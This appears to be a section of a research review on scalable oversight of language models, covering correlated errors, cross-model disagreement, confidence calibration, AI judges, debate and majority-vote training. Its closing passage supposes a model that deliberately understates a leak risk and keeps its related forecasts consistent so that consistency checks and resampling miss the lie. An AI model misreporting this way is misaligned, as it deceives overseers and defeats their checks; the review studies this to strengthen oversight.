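P(B gives the same wrong answer | A is wrong) = P(B is wrong | A is wrong) × P(same answer | both are wrong)

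and Kim and colleagues measured only the last factor. Suppose model A makes 100 self-consistent errors. Model B gets 60 of these questions right, gives A's wrong answer to 24 and gives other wrong answers to 16. When both are wrong, they agree 60% of the time (24 out of 40). If B repeats A's answer in every sample on only 10 of the 24, the overlap of self-consistent errors is 10%. So one pair of models can produce both a figure of 60% and a figure of 10%. An overseer who compared A's answer with one answer from B would see a disagreement on 76 of the 100 errors.

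These numbers are invented, and the choice of second model matters. Llama3.1-70B is much larger than Qwen2.5-14B, so it probably gets many questions right that the smaller model gets wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one of them was wrong. For four pairs of models on GPQA, the rate ranged from 2% to 47%.

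Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Their regression for the HELM leaderboard implies that two models from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both miss if both have average accuracy, and to about 74% if both are one standard deviation above average. One reason may be that strong models fail mainly on questions with an especially tempting wrong option or a mistaken official answer.

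Some mistakes are common to many models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options, and found 160 questions that every model got wrong. Across those questions, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, the level expected by chance, to 100%. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models and found that when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50–71% of the time, compared with 27–38% expected from how often each model chose each option. These figures come from only 12 to 15 questions per pair.

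### Is a crowd of different models better?

Adding models to a vote doesn't guarantee an improvement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote by 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but 15 random guesses on a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time, so this figure is weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that the group knew the answer.

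Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models to estimate the probability of events from an online prediction market. The main test used 94 questions whose outcomes became known after the models' training data ended. The plain average of the 15 probabilities had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than guessing, and a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. A logistic regression that learned each model's weight from 160 older questions had an AUROC of 0.633 and a Brier score of 0.241.

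Douven argues that the regression did better because it used differences between the models' errors. The size of a model's weight correlated with how independent its errors were (0.48) but not with how accurate it was (−0.08). Nine models had negative weights, so a higher probability from one of them lowered the forecast. With only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 is weak evidence. The gain over a constant 50% was also small, and some of the improvement over the plain average may come from less extreme forecasts. A formula based on the difference between two models scored almost as well (0.243), and it can only give probabilities between 27% and 73%.

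Discussion is another way to combine models. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into groups of three. The models answered separately, then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds to reach a consensus. When groups with one model from each company estimated the number of disks in a jar from a photograph, their squared error (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.164, compared with 0.195 for the average of their separate answers.

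Discussion among three copies of the same model produced no measurable improvement over averaging their separate answers. This held for all three models, both for the disks and for judging research papers. The result is relevant to sequential self-revision as well as to resampling, because each copy could read the others' reasoning and revise its answer.

Even so, in three of the four tasks, averaging one model's separate answers was more accurate than the mixed group's consensus. Google's model was best at estimating disks and predicting football results, and Anthropic's was best at judging papers. But someone without the answers could not have known which model to trust.

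### Disagreement between models as a warning

A second model may be more useful for finding errors than for outvoting them. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) gave GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 screenshots with instructions and asked them where to click. They flagged a click as doubtful if a second click landed too far from it. The table shows the share of wrong clicks that this check caught.

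| Model that made the click | Second click by the same model | Second click by another model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 17% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.8 | 27% | 52% |

The other model caught far more errors, but it also flagged more clicks overall, so an overseer would have more to check. A plain vote was much less useful. On 600 items, a vote over three attempts by GPT-6.1 missed the target 12.7% of the time, and a vote among all three models missed it 12.3% of the time. When a model scored and compared the different candidates instead, the miss rate fell to 9.3%.

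Other studies support using disagreement between models in this way. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) found that when one model's own samples agreed, different models disagreed more on wrong answers. They measured how similar answers were across five small models and within one model, then added the difference to the usual measure of uncertainty. The combined measure ranked answers better than the usual one alone. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) avoids extra samples by measuring how improbable the first model's answer is according to a second model.

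Tan and colleagues added a probe of a second model's internal activity, which raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ questions, with probes trained on the same question set, the combined score rose from 0.825 to 0.836 when the second model was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen, and to 0.845 when it was a model of the same size from a different family, Llama. Larger second models raised the score further, to 0.869 with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen and 0.879 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The method needs labeled training data and access to internal activity, so most users of commercial models can't use it.

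None of these methods can reveal an error that the second model shares. If both models confidently give the same wrong answer, their agreement will look like confirmation.

### Why do the errors repeat?

Tan and colleagues suggest that a model repeats a mistake across samples because of common misconceptions in its training data or biases it picks up in later training, but they tested neither cause. Both could also explain why different models share errors, since companies train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods.

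Models agree partly because they share some habits that don't depend on knowledge. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet the agreement between some pairs of models reached 0.35 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. One shared habit may be the preference for certain option positions that Ding found. When the options were reordered, the leading answer still referred to the same option text on only 35% of questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1.

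Another likely cause is the loss of variety during post-training, which turns a model of raw text into an assistant. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Many Minds from One Model*, review evidence that post-training narrows a model's answers to a few patterns, and that raising the temperature mostly changes the wording. They added small random offsets to a model's internal calculations and kept them fixed throughout each reply, so every reply came from a slightly different copy of the model. The copies gave more varied answers to open-ended questions.

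On MMLU-Pro, the right answer also appeared more often among up to 16 replies from the copies than among ordinary samples. But 16 random guesses at a ten-option question would include the right answer 81% of the time, so more varied answers can produce this result without any greater knowledge. Disagreement among the copies is useful as a confidence score only if they disagree more on questions the model gets wrong than on those it gets right.

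Reasoning can make errors repeat even when training is held constant. Althoubi used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a chain of reasoning, and drew eight samples for each problem. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the chance that two different wrong samples match is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

With five wrong samples, four of which give the same answer, C is 12/20, or 0.6. Turning reasoning on raised average C in all ten comparisons across model sizes and question sets, typically by about 0.13. For the larger model on GPQA, it rose from 0.61 to 0.74. The increase was similar on problems where the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning, so it isn't only because reasoning leaves harder problems unsolved.

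Reasoning also made errors much rarer. The share of problems that most samples got wrong fell from 37% to 14%. This improved accuracy far more than the loss of variety reduced it. Confidence estimates, however, were worse with reasoning on the four question sets other than MATH-500. The AUROC of the smaller model's agreement rate on those sets was 0.87 without reasoning and 0.81 with it, although the differences on individual question sets were uncertain.

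### Does revision expose errors that resampling repeats?

No study seems to have measured how often a model changes a wrong answer when asked to revise it, if it gives that same answer in every sample, and the existing evidence is indirect. Measuring this would require collecting questions that produce such answers, asking the model to revise them, and counting how many change.

The most relevant result comes from Tan and colleagues' experiment, where the true-or-false check reached an average AUROC of 0.66 on self-consistent errors. So a model can sometimes recognize a mistake that it makes every time. But the AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.75, and the model only had to give a verdict, not revise its answer.

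The strongest evidence for revision comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that it solved a competition problem that none of 128 independent samples got right. One problem is not enough to judge by, and the wrong samples may have given many different answers rather than the same one.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that reflection helped mainly on questions that a model usually got wrong, and tended to do harm on those it usually got right. Resampling fails on the questions a model usually gets wrong, so the result seems promising, but revision can hardly do harm there because there are almost no right answers to spoil. To get enough wrong answers, the researchers also used replies to slightly altered versions of the questions. Errors in those replies may be easier for a model to spot than errors in the replies it would give to the original questions.

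Other results are less encouraging. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, five models without extended reasoning improved 233 answers by revising them and made 342 worse. In 56% of the cases where a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had repeated it. *FoE* (2026) found that reflection within a reasoning model's reply removed very few of its errors, and that later solutions in the same reply often only appeared to correct a mistake. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) studied whether models agree with their own answers when evaluating them. It found that more self-consistent models were more likely to repeat known medical mistakes, but that a single model's consistency on a topic did not predict where it would make mistakes.

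*Reflective Confidence* (2025) reports that reflection worked well on a different kind of error. When a model's confidence dropped partway through a solution, asking it to reflect led to a right answer 66% of the time, compared with 35% for going back and regenerating the next part. A self-consistent error might never trigger this method, because the model's confidence may stay high throughout.

The same problem affects any method that is used only when there are signs of doubt. Shi and colleagues gave a model a second, zoomed-in view of the area around its first click. Using this view only when two clicks disagreed lowered Gemini 3.8's miss rate from 35.5% to 31.0%, while using it every time lowered the rate to 12.5%. Most of the errors that a closer look could fix had therefore produced no disagreement. The zoomed-in view also added detail, which asking a model to reconsider the same text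 does not do.

A direct test would have to include questions where every sample gives the right answer as well as questions where every sample gives the same wrong one, because a changed answer suggests an error only if revision changes wrong answers more often than right ones.

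## What changes when the overseer cannot check the answers?

An overseer uses confidence scores to decide whether to accept each output, send it to a person or pass it to a stronger model. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 150 of them wrong, and people have time to review 200. The overseer draws several samples for each output, sends people the 200 with the least agreement and accepts the other 800. If 60 of the errors are self-consistent, meaning all their samples agree, they come last in the queue. As long as at least 200 outputs show some disagreement, reviewers see none of those 60 errors, and the accepted outputs have an error rate of at least 7.5%.

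Reviewing 200 outputs at random would be worse, since it would find only 30 errors on average. But a few random reviews are still useful. If reviewers check the 150 outputs with the least agreement and 50 random ones from the rest, the random checks will find only three or four of the 60 self-consistent errors. But they will give the overseer a rough estimate of how often accepted outputs are wrong, which agreement cannot provide.

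The overseer also has to decide how confident to be before accepting an answer without review. Under the rule in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the overseer should accept an answer when its chance of being right is at least 1 − c, where c is the cost of a review and accepting a wrong answer costs 1. If a review costs 0.05, the answer needs at least a 95% chance of being right. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 outputs are unanimous, including the 60 self-consistent errors. A unanimous output is then right only 90% of the time, so the overseer should review it. Reviewing all 600 would cost 30, while an overseer who treated full agreement as certainty would accept them all, at a cost of 60.

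A long answer may contain both true and false claims, so a single score doesn't show which part to check. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) splits answers into short claims and scores each one by how often it appears in other samples, by a separate confidence rating, or by a mixture of the two. For GPT-4o on trivia questions, scores based only on agreement were closer to the true success rate than rescaled token probabilities (calibration error of 0.006 versus 0.096), but less useful for choosing what to review (AUROC of 0.62 versus 0.77).

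### Calibrating on easier questions

The overseer needs questions with known answers to turn an agreement rate into a probability of being right. These questions are often easier than the ones that need oversight, and the same agreement rate can correspond to a different probability on harder questions. In the earlier example with two-option questions, each sample is right 90% of the time on ordinary questions and 30% of the time on misleading ones. The table shows how often the answer is right when five samples agree.

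| Share of misleading questions | Unanimous answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 97% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 90% | 29% |

An overseer who calibrated the score on the first mix and used it on the second would accept answers with 97% confidence when 78% of them are right. Real questions show a similar pattern. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rose sharply with difficulty.

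Dey and colleagues tested a way to adjust a score to new questions without knowing their answers. They first train a second predictor on questions with known answers, giving it more information than the score alone. They then run this predictor on the new questions and fit a curve that converts the original score into the predictor's estimates, never giving a higher score a lower probability. The predictor's errors do no harm if they cancel out among answers with the same score. But if its predictions are eight points too high everywhere, the adjusted score will be too, and collecting more new questions won't correct it.

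Dey and colleagues tested this method on two 3-billion-parameter models, changing the difficulty, task or subject of the questions for each. In these six settings, its average squared error was 4.9–16.4% lower than that of a curve fitted only to the old questions. Results on harder competition mathematics were less consistent. Refitting the curve on the harder problems lowered the Llama model's squared error by 0.006 overall but raised it by 0.005 in prealgebra, and the Qwen model showed no clear gain. The first experiments adapted scores based on token probabilities, and those on competition mathematics adapted a score learned from labeled answers, so neither shows how well the method would adapt agreement rates.

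### Auditing a repaired score

A score can be perfectly calibrated and still miss an obvious pattern of errors. In an example from Dey and colleagues, every answer has a confidence of 0.9, 80% of answers are right, and all the wrong ones confuse minutes with hours. Lowering every score to 0.8 removes the calibration error but reduces the average squared error only from 0.17 to 0.16. In general,

squared error = unavoidable noise + information the score leaves out + error in its scale

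and rescaling can change only the last term. In the example, the scale is now right and there is no noise, so the remaining 0.16 comes entirely from missing information. An overseer who noticed which questions involved converting time units could remove all of it.

Dey and colleagues propose an audit for such patterns. It takes the difference between each answer's outcome and its score, then tests whether these differences are related to features of the question. Several answers to the same prompt often share a mistake, so treating every answer as independent could make a well-calibrated score fail the audit. The audit therefore treats prompts as the independent units and compares differences only across prompts. In seven simulated cases with calibrated scores, it raised a false alarm 4.9–5.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

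Correlation between answers to the same question also limits how much an overseer can learn from repeated samples when calibrating a score. If the correlation is 0.6, ten answers to each of 100 questions provide about as much information as 156 independent examples, not 1,000.

Before replacing a score, the overseer should also test whether the new one is better. Dey and colleagues treat this test as a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. After each question with a known answer, the stake grows if the new score was closer to the outcome than the old one, and shrinks if it was further away. If the new score is no better on average, the stake has at most a 5% chance of finishing at 20 or more, so finishing that high is good evidence of an improvement. In 47,400 comparisons using stored results, this test led to a better score being adopted 43% of the time, compared with 15% for a more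 conventional statistical bound.

Even a real improvement in squared error can lead to worse decisions. In one of the mathematics tests, the overseer accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.9. Adjusting the Qwen model's confidence scores lowered the highest from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of accepted answers fell from 73% to zero. A threshold that suited the old scores may need to be reset for the adjusted ones.

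### A guarantee of agreement with people

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method for setting confidence thresholds with a statistical guarantee. The judges are language models that decide which of two texts is better. A cheap model judges first, and a stronger model takes over if the first is not confident enough. If no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and an overseer could send the case to a person.

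The method chooses each threshold using a few hundred cases that people have already judged. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it in steps, each time calculating an upper limit on how often the judge's accepted verdicts disagree with people. It stops before this limit exceeds the target. If the user wants at most 10% disagreement and accepts a 10% risk of missing this target, the method allows at most five disagreements in 100 accepted verdicts. With no disagreements, 22 accepted verdicts are enough.

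The table shows results for conversations with chatbots, at a target of 85% agreement. The researchers repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different random splits of the data.

| Rule | Cases with a verdict | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 judges if its confidence is at least 0.85 | 95% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold fitted to the known cases without a safety margin | 61% | 54% |
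| Three judges, thresholds with the guarantee | 63% | 91% |

Treating the confidence score as a probability failed almost every time. With the guarantee, the method reached the target in 91% of runs but gave no verdict on 37% of cases. People also disagreed more with each other on the cases the judges left undecided.

The judges' confidence came from agreement among five different prompts. Each prompt included examples of one person's preferences, and the confidence score was the average probability of the preferred verdict across the prompts. For GPT-4 on one set of chatbot answers, this method lowered calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. With random preferences in the examples, the error was still only 0.113, so most of the gain came from varying the examples. This supports spreading samples over several prompts.

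The guarantee assumes that the known cases come from the same population as the new ones. Jung and colleagues tested a violation of this assumption by setting thresholds on the outputs of some chatbots and applying them to the outputs of others. The method still reached its target in more than 90% of runs. But both groups of chatbots answered the same general kind of question, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on questions too hard for people to judge.

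A bigger problem for scalable oversight is that the guarantee covers only agreement with people, who may be wrong. Suppose people choose the right one of two answers 85% of the time, and a judge agrees with them 90% of the time. The judge could be right anywhere from 75% to 95% of the time, depending on how many of their mistakes it shares.

### Choosing a judge that makes different mistakes

Passing an uncertain answer to another model is less useful if that model tends to make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this similarity by comparing how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

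similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree on about 65% of the questions if their errors were unrelated. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42.

Nine models judged free-text answers from other models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After accounting for the accuracy of the models they judged, the correlation between score and similarity was still 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model answered 41% correctly and the Llama model 51%.

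This probably doesn't require favoritism toward a related model. A judge without the correct answer has to rely on its own knowledge, so it will tend to accept mistakes it would have made itself. In the example of 1,000 outputs, a second model that shares 40 of the 60 self-consistent errors could expose only the other 20.

Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. Part of the measured similarity may arise because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models both get every question in the easier half right, and each gets 60% of the rest right, with unrelated errors. Each model's accuracy is again 80%, but their similarity is 0.15 instead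 of zero. The study covered only multiple-choice questions and models from 2024 or earlier, so it is better evidence that shared errors are a risk than of how similar current models' errors are.

### What debate adds to self-revision

In debate, two models argue for different answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Each debater wins by exposing flaws in the other's answer. In self-revision, a model has to find the flaws in its own answer, and choice-supportive bias may make it less likely to change that answer. Debate can also simplify the judge's task. If two models disagree about a 30-step proof, their arguments may narrow the dispute to one step that the judge can check.

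Debate works only if a debater can find the flaw and the judge can recognize it. If the models share a misconception, the one assigned the correct answer may have no good argument for it. The judge may also prefer the more persuasive side to the correct one.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate with weaker models as judges in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Debate also improved on the judge answering alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but results were mixed on other tasks. Debate therefore helped in these tests mainly by giving the judge information that a model revising its own answer already has.

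Cross-examination is a related method in which one model questions another about its answer and looks for contradictions. Abbasli and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA questions. It reduced calibration error from 0.277 with token probabilities to 0.112 for GPT-4o, and from 0.325 with stated confidence to 0.066 for DeepSeek-R1, but increased it for all three small open models. The researchers conclude that models are often confidently wrong on such questions and that cross-examination can help correct this.

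The reported figures do not fit that explanation. They include the average error rate as an overseer goes from accepting only the most confident answers to accepting all of them. For GPT-4o, this average was 0.002, even though the confidence score tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. That is possible only if nearly all the answers counted as right. The high calibration errors would then mean that the scores were too low, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether cross-examination exposes confident mistakes.

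### Training a model to agree with itself

A developer without correct answers might also use agreement among a model's answers to train it. Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. With a majority-vote reward, the model answers each question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. This trains the model to increase the same agreement that is used to measure its confidence.

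He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what this reward does to a single question. If the most common answer has probability p, a full update would raise it to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its previous version. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 40% and the right one 35%. With β = 1, three full updates raise the wrong answer to 93% and reduce the right one to 4%. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. The agreement rate ends up much higher, and the model is less likely to be right.

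Chance may determine which answer comes to dominate. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, trained three models with this reward on multiple-choice questions. When two answers started out almost equally likely, random variation in the first few groups of samples could decide between them. In runs that lasted 300 steps, once an answer reached a probability of 95%, no other answer overtook it on any of 1,792 questions.

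Majority-vote training often works well at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used it to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. When they trained on one large set of competition problems, the model's accuracy on separate tests initially rose as fast as it did with training on the correct answers. After about 400 to 600 steps, accuracy began to fall, while the model's repeated answers to the same question suddenly agreed much more often. Eventually, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

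*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of the same failure. After majority-vote training, a small Qwen model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the speed of a wheel. All its samples agreed both times, so it earned the full reward. An overseer who measured confidence by the agreement rate would have been fully confident in both answers.

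He and colleagues tried five rewards based on agreement or confidence and found the same rise and fall with nearly all settings. Even their most stable setup collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Performance on individual questions may decline earlier. Lin, Kuai and colleagues tracked individual problems in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and found that the model got worse on 21.6% of them during training and newly learned to solve only 0.7%. A small Llama model got worse on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems. It cannot have gone from right to wrong on all of them, because its overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Qwen3-4B, which reliably solved most of the problems at the start, got worse on only 0.8%.

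There is also evidence that wrong majority answers often do little harm. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that each training step combines many questions, and that a question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answer. Mistakes that push the model in unrelated directions therefore mostly cancel out. Randomly reversing about 30% of the correct rewards left the average direction of training almost unchanged, but reversing a similar share by a rule based on answer length turned it by more than 90 degrees, so the updates no longer moved the model in the correct direction. Errors in majority votes behaved more like the random reversals.

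Correct answers are still a better training reward than majority votes. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 20 steps with each. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a vote over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with correct answers. Majority-vote training also made the model's rate of agreement with its most common answer a more overconfident estimate of its accuracy. The agreement rate exceeded accuracy by 0.09 before training and by 0.15 after it, while the gap stayed at 0.09 to 0.10 with correct answers.

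Developers can reduce the damage by weakening or skipping updates that look risky. Lin and colleagues did this by tracking how often the most common answer changed, which cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0% for the small Llama model. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that such safeguards still tie the reward to the model's own answers. Rewards from outside the model, such as running a program or checking a formal proof, are more promising according to He and colleagues.

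### Rewarding accurate confidence

A different approach is to reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines a reward for being right with a penalty based on the Brier score. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence, the reward can be written as

reward = y − (q − y)²

Suppose the answer has a 60% chance of being right. A model that states 60% confidence gets an average reward of 0.36, while one that states 95% gets 0.24. For any chance p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, which gives an average reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In the paper's experiments, this reward improved calibration on both familiar and new kinds of tasks without much loss of accuracy, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration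 worse.

The exact form of the penalty matters. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that some newer rewards do not necessarily encourage calibrated confidence. A simple absolute penalty, |q − y|, where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, can reward exaggeration. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.48 for stating 60% but only 0.40 for stating 100%.

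Computing the Brier reward also requires knowing whether each answer is right. If a developer replaced the correct answer with the model's most common one, p would become the chance of agreeing with the majority. The model would then maximize its reward by accurately predicting how often it agrees with the majority and, since its average reward would then be p², by giving the same answer as often as possible. Training on questions with known correct answers avoids this, but an overseer still has to rely on the model's calibration carrying over to harder questions.

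### Checking answers against each other

When nobody knows the correct answer, an overseer can still check whether a model's answers to related questions fit together. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2024) and tested it on chess positions, forecasts and legal decisions. For example, the chance that an event happens by June cannot be higher than the chance that it happens by December. If a model's forecasts break this rule, the overseer knows that at least one of them is wrong without waiting for the outcome.

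Such checks differ from resampling because they use different questions instead of repeating the same one. Each time it is asked, a model might forecast a 70% chance that a bill will pass, so its agreement rate is 1. If it also forecasts a 50% chance that the bill will fail, the two probabilities add up to 120%. The second forecast implies a 50% chance of passing, and averaging this with the first gives 60%. As with averaging two confidence judgments from one person, the result is certain to have a better Brier score than the mean of the two forecasts' scores (here by 0.01), but this doesn't show whether 60% is close to the truth.

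Inconsistency may still be a useful warning sign. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues found that forecasters with more consistent predictions tended to have better Brier scores. An overseer could use consistency to compare models before outcomes are known. However, the correlation is across forecasters, and an individual forecast can be consistent and still be wrong.

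A model that misreports on purpose can also pass these checks. Suppose it estimates a 20% chance of a chemical leak each year but reports 2%. If it calculates every related forecast from the false figure, it will report a 98% chance of no leak this year and about a 4% chance of at least one leak in two years. These answers are consistent with each other, and fresh samples will also agree if the model uses the same false figure every time. The model can also defend that figure when an overseer asks it to reconsider. Resampling has a better chance of exposing a lie that the model invents separately in each context, since the details may differ. To expose the consistent lie, an overseer would have to compare the forecasts with evidence from outside the model, such as how often leaks actually happen.
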